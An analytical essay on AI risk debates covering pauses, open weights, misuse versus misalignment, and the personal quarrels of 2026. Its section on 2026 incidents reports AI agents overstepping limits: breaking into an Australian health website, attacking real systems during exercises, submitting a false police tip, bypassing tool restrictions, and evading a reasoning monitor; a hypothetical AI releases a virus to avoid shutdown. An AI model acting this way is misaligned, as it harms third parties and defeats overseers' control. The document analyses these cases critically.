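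Hendrycks and colleagues propose a strategy that combines nonproliferation, economic competitiveness and deterrence. For nonproliferation, they want governments to track advanced chips and protect the weights of leading models from theft. They also oppose publishing the weights of dangerous models, because publication can't be reversed. They argue that these controls would give society time to build resilience. Controls aimed at rogue actors can't stop rival states, so for those they rely on deterrence. Any country that sought dominance through superintelligence would expect others to sabotage its project before it succeeded. A commenter on Hendrycks's post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* objected that cyberattacks can rarely disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that there are dozens of major data center campuses. Bombing the campuses would do longer-lasting damage, but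 it could also start a war.

The two positions are closer than their names suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access to a new model might help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview first to organisations that could use it to secure their software. According to the House committees, the head start lasted about five months. Z.ai tried something similar on a much smaller scale. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards.

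Advocates and skeptics still disagree about how much a delay of a few months is worth and what governments should give up for a longer one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if restrictions gain only a few months, it is urgent to use that time to build defences. They also admit that the US government has done little of this. Resilience requires many agencies, companies and legislators to cooperate, while a president acting alone can restrict an AI company. Skeptics who oppose controls because they think resilience is better ought to say who will fund it, since without funding the only alternative to controls is doing nothing.

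### "If we stop, China will build it"

This argument depends on at least three unstated premises: that China could continue without American models to copy, that a Chinese system would be at least as dangerous as an American one, and that neither an agreement nor a threat could make China stop too.

The House committees' report weakens the premise about copying, although both chairmen want America to win the race. The committees found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities it took from American models. If that's right, an American pause would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have fewer new abilities to take. We can't tell from the report how far they would get by themselves. The rest of the evidence supports the argument better. A developer who is four to seven months behind needs about that long to catch up with a rival who has stopped. A two-year American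 pause would therefore probably end with China ahead, unless US limits on chip exports held it back.

People who make this argument also tend to assume that being first matters. Aschenbrenner argues that a three-month lead could decide everything, while LeCun argues that breakthroughs spread too fast for anybody to keep a decisive lead. Both oppose slowing down, but for conflicting reasons, so an advocate who answers only one of them will seem evasive to people who agree with the other. If LeCun is right, winning the race gives a lead of only a few months, which isn't worth much extra risk. Aschenbrenner has to explain what the winner would do in those months that the loser couldn't do afterwards.

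### "Open models are safer because everyone can inspect them"

The argument that releasing AI models openly makes them safer comes from open-source software, where outsiders read the code, find flaws and publish fixes. It assumes that people can find the dangers in a model by inspecting it, that somebody can then fix every copy, and that friendly inspectors will do more good than hostile ones do harm.

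Inspecting a model is harder than inspecting a program. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) gives the size of that model as 320 billion parameters, and no expert can predict what the model will do by reading them. Testers mostly have to run it and watch. The House committees warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. But open weights let far more people inspect a model. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when only a few companies have the best models, only those companies' researchers have the deep access that safety research needs.

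The premise that every copy can be fixed is the weakest of the three. If Z.ai published a safer version of its model tomorrow, a criminal could keep using the old one. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards, which the House committees say costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The Decoder notes that users can run such models on private systems, where nobody controls access. Even honest users can be slow to switch. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take six months.

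Openness does protect people from some dangers. Airbnb runs its Chinese models on servers in the United States, which the committees acknowledge greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. It couldn't do that with a closed Chinese model that ran only on its maker's computers. So the argument works fairly well for a company worried about its supplier, but badly for a government worried about the company's attackers. The committees didn't conclude that open models are too dangerous to allow. One of their 12 recommendations is an American programme to build open-weight models, because they expect businesses to use cheap open models whoever makes them.

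### "A pause would work"

At the DealBook Summit in New York on 18 November 2026, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the biggest AI training runs. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reported that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but he said companies had blocked them for years, so now "we're going to need a more blunt intervention." Narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would be exempt. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and would use the time to make them more secure and help repair critical infrastructure. Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, replied that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state."

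Hodak's reply is similar to Andreessen's remark about monitoring every computer. Whether Hodak's objection is fair depends on how small a training run can be and still produce something dangerous. The biggest runs need enormous data centers, and there are few of them. Inspecting those is more like inspecting nuclear plants than spying on citizens, so his objection is too strong if the pause covers only those sites. He would be right if somebody could train an equally dangerous model on equipment that fits in an ordinary office building.

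Because the pause would be "indefinite," his objection grows stronger with time. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed to train a given model every year. After four years, a data center with a sixteenth of the capacity could train it in the same time. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller data centers to keep the same model out of reach. This would be much less of a problem for a one-year pause. The exemption for narrow models adds another difficulty, because inspectors would have to know the purpose of a training run as well as its size, which means looking at a company's data and code.

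Hendrycks could answer that even an imperfect pause is worthwhile. If most large training runs stop, progress slows, and the developers who cheat have fewer new ideas to copy. But a pause does nothing about abilities that have already spread. The attacker who broke into the South Korean banks used an existing model, and others could do the same during a pause. Hendrycks's plan to spend the time on security deals with that danger better than the pause itself.

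It also matters who would take part in a pause. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks co-wrote in 2025, called a voluntary moratorium toothless and relied on the threat of sabotage to restrain rival states. The pause he described at the summit could be mandatory, since he expected politicians to act, but a US law wouldn't bind China. Supporters of a pause need either the threat of sabotage or a treaty that each side can check. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). If inspectors could verify a training run without reading a company's secrets, that would answer much of Hodak's objection and remove one of the main reasons for thinking that China would cheat.

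## When does a claim of AI danger mean misuse, and when misalignment?

A claim of AI danger refers to misuse if a person intends the harm, and to misalignment if the AI system pursues a goal that neither its makers nor its users want. A remedy for one may do nothing about the other. A pause on training might keep a company from building a system that nobody can control, but it wouldn't stop criminals from using the models that already exist.

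### A test with two questions

Misuse and misalignment differ in whose aim caused the harm and what fix would have prevented it. An aim here means the result that a person's or system's behaviour works towards, so an AI system can have one without being conscious. In the four imaginary cases below, the same engineered virus kills the same number of people.

1. A cult member gets help from an AI model to make the virus, and releases it.
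2. A university puts an AI system in charge of vaccine research. The system calculates that people may shut it down before it finishes, and releases the virus to stop them.
3. An AI system runs the ventilation in a laboratory that stores the virus. A broken sensor gives it a false reading, it opens the wrong vent, and the virus escapes.
4. Several drug companies let AI run their laboratories. Each would like to keep its human inspectors, but inspections are slow, and a company that keeps them loses business to the others. They all drop them, and nobody notices a leak.

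| Case | Kind of danger | Whose aim caused the harm? | What would have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misuse | The cult member's | A model that refuses such requests, or checks on who buys dangerous materials |
| 2 | Misalignment | The AI system's | A system that accepts being shut down, or one with no means of releasing anything |
| 3 | Accident | Nobody's | A second sensor |
| 4 | Structural pressure | Nobody's, since each company only wanted to stay in business | An inspection rule that binds every company |

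The idea of structural pressure comes from Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who study AI policy. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), they argued that people sort AI risks into accidents and misuse, and so look only at the last step before the harm. One of their examples was the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car had detected her in time to brake, so better detection wouldn't have saved her. But engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that frequent braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. Less pressure on the engineers might have prevented her death.

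Zwetsloot and Dafoe counted any unintended behavior by a system as an accident, including misalignment. It helps to separate misalignment from other accidents because a misaligned system may work around the repair. A locked door behind the vent would have contained the leak in the third case, but the system in the second case would have looked for a way past the door.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) puts accidents and misuse on one path to extinction and misaligned goals on another, because the two paths require different levels of AI ability. A knowledgeable chatbot might be enough to help the cult member, whereas the misaligned system in the usual story can do most things at least as well as people.

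Companies already build safeguards that deal with only one kind of danger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it made the model's weights harder to steal and added measures to keep people from using it to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to the announcement that thezvi quoted in *Claude 4 You*. Those measures might stop the cult member, but they wouldn't help with the vaccine system, because the researchers who gave it the task had no bad intentions.

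### How each side mixes them up

Advocates often start with a terrorist who uses AI to make a virus, because that is easier to picture than a machine with the wrong aims, and finish by warning that humanity will lose control of AI. This shift from misuse to misalignment is easy to miss because "control" can refer to either. Governments can lose control over who uses AI while every AI system still obeys its user, as it does in the terrorist's case.

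Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI system built to find medicines could also propose thousands of possible chemical weapons. The experiment is good evidence that AI can be misused, but the system was doing what the researchers wanted, so it isn't evidence about whether AI systems will develop aims of their own. It does support one part of the misalignment argument, that a capable system could find the means to kill a lot of people. Advocates still have to show why a system would try to do so.

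Bengio avoided this in his interview before the Munk Debate by arguing for the two dangers separately.

Skeptics make the opposite mistake when they say that the real danger is bad people and therefore ignore misalignment. Misalignment can be the smaller risk and still justify precautions. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.9% from misuse and 0.1% from misalignment. The cheaper precaution in the earlier calculation was worth taking at any risk above 0.02%, so a similar precaution would be worth taking against misalignment alone.

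Eric Schmidt's statements show how someone can change their mind about misuse but not misalignment. Asked in 2016 about AI causing extinction, he wondered whether people wouldn't just notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues note that malicious use worried him more than superintelligence did. An advocate who quotes the 2023 warning to support concerns about loss of control is citing a warning that was mainly about misuse.

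According to Truong and colleagues, LeCun argued on Fridman's podcast that the dangers of rogue superintelligence, bioweapons and AI-driven persuasion are all overstated, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. But his remedies for one of these dangers don't work for the others.

- The AI assistants he expects could block propaganda, because propaganda has to reach somebody as a message. They couldn't block a virus.
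- A design that makes AI obey humans would help against a rogue system. But an obedient system would also obey the cult member unless its makers added a rule against it.
- Gradual development gives engineers time to correct a system's aims, and it also gives criminals a slightly better tool at each step.

LeCun may be right about all three, but he needs a separate argument for each. The study's language models worded the conclusion, so some of the merging may not be his. Still, Yampolskiy was arguing only about controlling superintelligence, and an argument about filtering propaganda does not address that.

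### Is the danger really human weakness?

Some skeptics go further and argue that the danger lies in human weakness and not in the machine. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed this argument from interviews and articles. By weakness they mean the ordinary limits of people's knowledge, judgement and character, and those of organisations, which can affect how people design, use or regulate AI. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, for instance, blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". In slightly shortened form, the argument runs:

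1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only where human weakness lets it.
2. So people can reduce the threat by reducing the relevant weaknesses.
3. People have good reasons to reduce those weaknesses anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

The argument holds for many of people's worries about AI. Three of the four virus cases don't require superintelligence, and better policing, maintenance or regulation would have prevented them. Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks, and they think recognising this could encourage effective regulation.

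The argument fails at its last step. If a zookeeper leaves a cage open and a tiger kills a visitor, the keeper is to blame, but the zoo still has to know how high a tiger can jump. Similarly, people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which weaknesses matter. Nothing in the argument rules out studying the scenarios and fixing the weaknesses.

The opening premise is also weaker than it looks. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who each work separately and sensibly, but whose results are dangerous in combination. A defender can fairly reply that failing to coordinate is a human weakness too, but by that standard every harm from any technology comes from human weakness if you trace it back far enough. The premise would then apply equally to collapsing bridges and contaminated medicines, and would be no particular help in making AI safe.

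People may also be unable to correct their weaknesses in time. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio, disagree so sharply about the risk that leading experts on at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. If the experts can't agree on whether there is a danger, it's hard to be confident that companies and legislators will find the weakness that matters before it does damage.

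Skeptics who argue that people are the main danger often add that people will have many chances to step in. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". The two arguments are in tension, because people fallible enough to be the main danger may not notice when they need to step in. Similarly, some safety advocates think people are too fallible to control a superintelligence but expect governments to keep to a worldwide pause for years.

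### What the agents did in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered parts of an Australian government website without permission. The site published statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was doing a health research task and reached both public and non-public data, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

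Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said the agent broke in after failing to get the information it was looking for. He compared the data to something behind a fence that wasn't particularly high. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes him as saying of the agent, "It wasn't asked to." OpenAI told the government about the breach on 10 September, in an email to a department's general address.

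An outside partner of Anthropic built hacking exercises in which Claude models had to retrieve a secret from an invented organisation. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left them connected, and in four incidents they broke into real systems. Anthropic disclosed three of these in July and called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgement and said the incidents showed two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing a task.

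Its researchers had reran the models from points partway through the incidents, with altered evidence. If false information had caused the attacks, better information should have stopped them. The results differed by model:

- Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
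- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.
- An unreleased research model had stopped by itself once it realised that the setting was real. In most of the reruns it carried on, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

Opus 4.7 looks the most like a system acting on a mistaken assumption, though it hardly checked that assumption. Mythos 5's behaviour is much harder to excuse as a mistake. Anthropic was investigating its own models, but it had less to gain from the harsher verdict than from the milder one it dropped. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

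In a test by Britain's AISI, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI reported no such behaviour in the other 34. A faulty set-up can't explain what happened, because AISI had deliberately left internet access on.

In October, Anthropic described milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody's server, submitted a sensitive form, and bypassed restrictions on data and limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal.

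Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to send Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case."

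The test gives different answers for these incidents.

| Incident | Whose aim caused the harm? | What would have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare website | The task was harmless research, but the agent pursued it by a route nobody wanted | Better protection for the data, or an agent that accepts a refusal |
| Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise | The testers wanted a simulated attack, and the model continued despite signs that the targets were real | Cutting the internet connection, or a model that stops when it might do real harm |
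| False police tip | Probably nobody's, since the model was practising on a page that it should have left alone | Keeping practice tasks off live websites, or a model that recognises a sensitive form |

### Security failure or early misalignment?

Each incident has at least two possible fixes, so people can disagree about what kind of event it was. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* blamed the faulty set-up and said the models had believed what their environment told them. That explanation fits Anthropic's July account much better than its September one.

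Zack Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, makes the strongest case for treating the Medicare breach as a security failure. He argues that people who predict extinction define superintelligence as something that can get past any security control, which makes security useless by definition and leaves alignment as the only hope. He quotes an OpenAI researcher known as Roon, who thinks people can't contain such systems in the long run and can only make them not want to do bad things. Korman concludes that "the doomers aren't warning of the risk; they are the risk", because he thinks this view draws attention away from controls that work.

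He is right that a definition can't show what security can do against existing systems. Anthropic itself believes none of the four incidents in its exercises would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet. The official response to the October report was also consistent with his view. According to Prokerala, the White House directed AI firms to secure their systems, and Anthropic restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

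But isolation suits a test much better than ordinary work. An agent that does health research needs the web, and OpenAI can't improve the security of other people's websites. Unless the agent stops when a website denies it access, every website it visits has to be secure enough to keep it out. Korman's charge against the doomers is also too broad. Hendrycks wants to use a pause to improve security, and Anthropic treats secure infrastructure as one of several layers of defence.

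Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, is harder on the advocates. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he dismissed as "complete and absolute nonsense" the idea that these systems will come alive, realise people are exploiting them and rise up. He takes agents more seriously than chatbots, which he compares to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and he worries about cybersecurity and product liability.

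Product liability has the advantage that a court can hold a company responsible without any theory of what its AI was trying to do. Fifteen state attorneys general (2026) took a similar view of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident when they accused OpenAI of releasing an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight". But the incidents support a different story from the one Kaplan rejects. The Medicare agent only had to keep looking for the data after it should have stopped, which doesn't require resenting anybody.

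Marles called the agent's behaviour "misaligned", and Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI about agents that had hijacked public websites "to coordinate rogue operations". Fortune reported that OpenAI also classed one of those cases, which involved a wiki, as misalignment. The best reason for seeing something new here is that no person seems to have wanted the break-in at the Medicare site. In an ordinary break-in, police can arrest the burglar, and the threat of prison deters others. Australia's inquiry will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges over the Medicare break-in.

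The incidents also fit the part of the advocates' theory that Bengio described to Griffiths, that some steps help with almost any goal. Swoboda and colleagues count acquiring resources among those steps, and in its exercise Mythos 5 tried to find money to pay for something it needed, though nobody had told it to acquire any. This is a small example, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide. The theory also predicts that more capable systems will resist being shut down, which these incidents don't test.

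So the incidents were security failures, and at least the Medicare breach and the Mythos 5 attack were misalignment as well. The real disagreement between Korman and Roon is whether security will keep working as the systems improve. Anthropic's findings on that are mixed. Its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in tests. But another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

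### When the line blurs

A skeptic can fairly object that the test is too simple, because when a person gives an agent a harmless task and it breaks rules to finish, the goal came from the person and only the method came from the machine. Definitions of misalignment don't settle how to classify such cases. Anthropic describes "agentic misalignment" as a model pursuing its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. The Medicare agent may not qualify, since it was still trying to do its research. It does qualify under Fortune's definition, an AI system failing to follow human intentions, but that definition also covers the ventilation system with the broken sensor.

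A useful test is whether the person who set the task would have approved the step if the agent had asked first. A researcher who wanted health statistics would presumably not have approved breaking into a government website, so the Medicare case belongs with misalignment. A manager who says "get me those figures, I don't care how" has accepted a break-in in advance, which is close to misuse. If a thief sends an agent to rob one company and it robs ten, the first robbery is misuse and the other nine are misalignment, unless the thief would have approved those too.

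An agent that reliably stopped to ask permission would probably have prevented the Medicare breach, but it wouldn't have prevented the cult member's attack, because the cult member would have said yes.

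## Why does the argument turn to the people making it?

Few people can judge for themselves whether a superintelligent AI would escape its makers' control, so most have to decide whom to trust. Asking what a speaker stands to gain is a sensible part of that decision. But in September 2026, much of the public argument shifted from AI to the people on each side of the debate.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him saying the two companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought they cared more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher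 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

On 14 September, President Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" on Truth Social and likened fears of AI to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he blamed a conspiracy for efforts to limit AI and said that he himself was enough of a guardrail. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, reported that he also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want to be regulated. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, wrote that Trump had recast the safety debate in starkly personal terms.

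A hoax requires someone who knows the story is false, so Trump was claiming both that AI won't take over and that the people who warn about it are lying. Coxon could be completely wrong about AI without having lied. Trump's question about the companies still deserves an answer, because firms rarely ask for rules and may expect to gain from them when they do.

### What a motive can and can't show

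The writer C. S. Lewis invented a character called Ezekiel Bulver, who discovered as a boy that he never had to show that anybody was wrong. He could assume it and go straight to explaining how they came to believe something so silly. Skeptics do this when they say that Amodei is worried because he runs an AI company, and advocates do it when they explain LeCun's lack of worry the same way.

In *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), Douglas Walton accepted that attacking a speaker isn't always a fallacy, because bias can be a fair reason to give someone's word less weight. The important difference is between testimony and argument. When Hubinger says that the chance of extinction is above 10%, he's giving testimony, and its value depends on his knowledge and honesty. When Bengio says that staying in operation helps an AI system reach almost any goal, he's giving an argument, and anyone can judge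 it without knowing who he is.

A made-up example shows how much a speaker's motive affects the weight of their testimony. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is dangerous, then hears a warning from one of three people.

| Who warns | Chance they would warn if AI were dangerous | Chance they would warn if it weren't | Listener's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
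| An expert with nothing to gain | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| An executive who profits from warnings | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| An employee who gives up valuable shares to speak | 16% | 2% | 47% |

The executive would have warned whether or not AI was dangerous, so the listener learns nothing from the warning and stays at 10%. A motive can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but the warning would be evidence that AI is safe only if the executive were more likely to give it when there was no danger.

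The employee's warning counts most because it required a sacrifice, which is one reason so many people noticed Coxon's. But his case is weaker than the table suggests, because AI companies employ thousands of people, and somebody would probably resign in alarm even if the danger were small. A resignation by any one of them is much weaker evidence of danger than a resignation by a particular person you had picked out beforehand.

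People who stay at AI companies face a similar question, since someone who thinks the chance of extinction is above 10% might be expected to stop working on AI. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) complains partly about tone. Wennerberg thought Hubinger reported the possibility of human extinction as though he were mentioning that his colleagues liked a card game. It's reasonable to wonder whether someone who talks like that believes what he says. But he may no longer be shocked by a thought he has every day, and he may stay because he thinks the company would be more dangerous without him.

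Some arguments rest partly on evidence and partly on trust in the people making them. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's judgement that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, so the company's interests were relevant. The remedy was to have someone else run the tests, as AISI and CAISI do with other models, so that nobody would need to settle whether Anthropic was sincere.

### Are the warnings marketing?

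In his essay on the supposed corporate plot, Alexander sorted the accusations against AI companies into three kinds. The first is that companies warn of extinction to advertise their AI, since a machine clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to do office work. The second is that they want to distract people from harms such as plagiarism and water use. The third is that they want regulatory capture, in which the government trusts only a few big, well-connected firms with AI and shuts out the rest. Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. Wennerberg reports that the tech critic Paris Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI products.

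Alexander thinks all of this is clearly false and gives three reasons.

Alexander begins with people who don't profit from warning about AI. Concern was common in the 2024 survey, although most respondents worked outside companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. The survey included too few insiders to prove Alexander's stronger claim that outsiders are just as worried as insiders. But he doesn't need that claim, because if concern is common among people who don't profit from it, profit can't be the main explanation.

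His other evidence concerns dates. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology, Dario Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence might destroy humanity in a 62-page recorded conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he hoped AI organisations could learn to cooperate on safety. He hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to avoid an arms race. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei didn't co-found Anthropic until 2021, so his interest in the company can't have caused a belief he already held in 2013.

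Commercial interest could still affect when Amodei warns of the danger and how loudly. Both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, as the Associated Press noted, and a reputation for making extremely powerful products is worth a lot then. Amodei can sincerely believe his warnings and still benefit from them. The dates rebut the charge that he made the danger up, but they do much less to rebut the charge that Anthropic uses it.

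Alexander also argues that such plots would be incredibly dumb. Telling the world that your product might kill everyone is a strange way to sell it, and it invites lawsuits and licensing laws. Regulatory capture makes more sense, because big companies can afford licences more easily than small ones. Yet the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress left the burden of proof on the government, and its evaluators would not have needed a licence. A company trying to shut out small rivals would have written something stricter. The draft did suit Anthropic in other ways, since it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic's interests therefore seem to explain the details of the bill better than they explain the company's warnings about AI.

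Even if Alexander is right on every point, he has only shown that the people warning about AI are honest, and honest people have predicted the end of the world many times. In the same essay, he mentions in brackets that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. He is using the same argument from motive that he attacks in the rest of the essay, but against the other side.

### Is the backlash an industry campaign?

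Advocates also allege a corporate plot. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, written for the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) argued that people close to the AI industry were driving the attacks on those who warned about AI after Coxon resigned. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, picked out dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks, and sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time) is a "doomer cult". Others tied AI safety to the "woke left" or criticised the evaluator METR.

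All nine lines of attack were in use before Coxon's resignation, and all nine increased sharply just after it. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to Andreessen's firm, a16z; to political groups such as Leading The Future, which Johnston says a16z helps fund; and to people around the White House. The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

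The links between the accounts are worth knowing, but the jump proves little about coordination. A post that reaches 100 million people will provoke its critics all at once, whether or not anybody organises them. To show coordination, Johnston would need evidence that wouldn't be expected from independent critics, such as payments or the same wording posted at the same hour. He also searched for accounts attacking advocates, so he couldn't show whether the advocates' side had a similar jump with similar backers. He grants that well-funded groups promote the warnings too, and he found heavy posting from critics with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss the fears as industry hype.

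The funding does affect how to count voices. If thirty accounts make the same complaint and one investor pays for twenty of them, a reader has heard from at most eleven independent sources. The same reasoning applies to thirty AI safety organisations with one donor.

His list of nine also includes the claim that existing liability laws could replace new regulation. This is a serious argument, and Jerry Kaplan and the state attorneys general come close to making it in different ways. It doesn't belong on a list with "doomer cult", and tracing its funders wouldn't show whether courts can deal with harm from AI.

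### Pinker and Alexander

The best-documented personal quarrel of the autumn began on 20 September, when Scott Alexander wrote on X that the psychologist Steven Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and offered to debate him anywhere, any time. In another post that day, he accused Pinker of mostly making or passing on personal attacks: that advocates are afraid of AI because they're male, that nobody can trust people with "unconventional lifestyles", and that everyone should laugh them out of the room.

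In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the online magazine Quillette on 26 September, Pinker (2026) refused to debate. He wrote that stage debates reduce a complicated question to two sides, reward zingers and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He had taken part in only one, also a Munk Debate, with Matt Ridley against Malcolm Gladwell and Alain de Botton, and didn't think anyone had learned much. He suggested betting on predictions that people can check. After what happened to the vote in Toronto, it's hard to disagree. He apologised for any offence, said he admired Alexander, and insisted that calling a scenario preposterous doesn't insult the people who believe it.

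On 6 October, Alexander (2026) agreed in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that debates are a bad way to find the truth. He said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing was "dishonorable" and would have liked to watch him squirm. He then turned to the arguments. Pinker replied on 23 November, in a piece that Quillette estimates takes 52 minutes to read.

Pinker wrote that doom scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can know only what someone has found out by observation and experiment.

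Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He also cited *g*, the general factor behind IQ tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found something similar in rats, primates and across animal species. He wrote that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast political events best, often without special training for each task.

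That evidence shows abilities rising together, though not at the same rate. A model can be far ahead of people in mathematics and behind them in running a laboratory. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues more generally that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts, and notes that one attempt to collect experts' definitions of it found more than 70. But advocates don't need a single scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky's story of an AI that escapes during training requires it to be very good at finding security flaws, hiding and planning, but it could be hopeless at everything else.

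Pinker's point about experiments holds up better, and a general factor doesn't refute it. A machine can't work out how fast a new virus spreads between people by thinking alone if nobody has measured it. The need for experiments may make a dangerous AI slower, though not impossible, and that matters to people like Dean Ball, who are counting on a warning.

Alexander has much the stronger case on past predictions. He quoted Pinker doubting in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 couldn't say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* recalls that Pinker, Marcus and two others were more impressed by GPT-3's mistakes, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-4 could answer the trophy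 question, and an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Alexander grants that progress will level off one day, but he sees no reason why it should do so just short of human ability.

Like a motive, a bad record is a good reason to give little weight to Pinker's next forecast of a ceiling, but it doesn't weaken his argument about experiments. The record is also evidence only about how capable AI will become. Improvements in models don't show what those models will want, or whether they'll want anything.

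Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, attacked the advocates' forecasts in turn. He opened with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote and the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. He pointed out that 2027 was about six weeks away. The scenario's authors had called 2027 their most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In the passage Pinker quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030, though a reader might think the authors expected extinction in 2027. According to Wennerberg, the project still expected in its November 2026 update that an AI would match a researcher at an AI company some time in 2027, so that part of the forecast can soon be checked.

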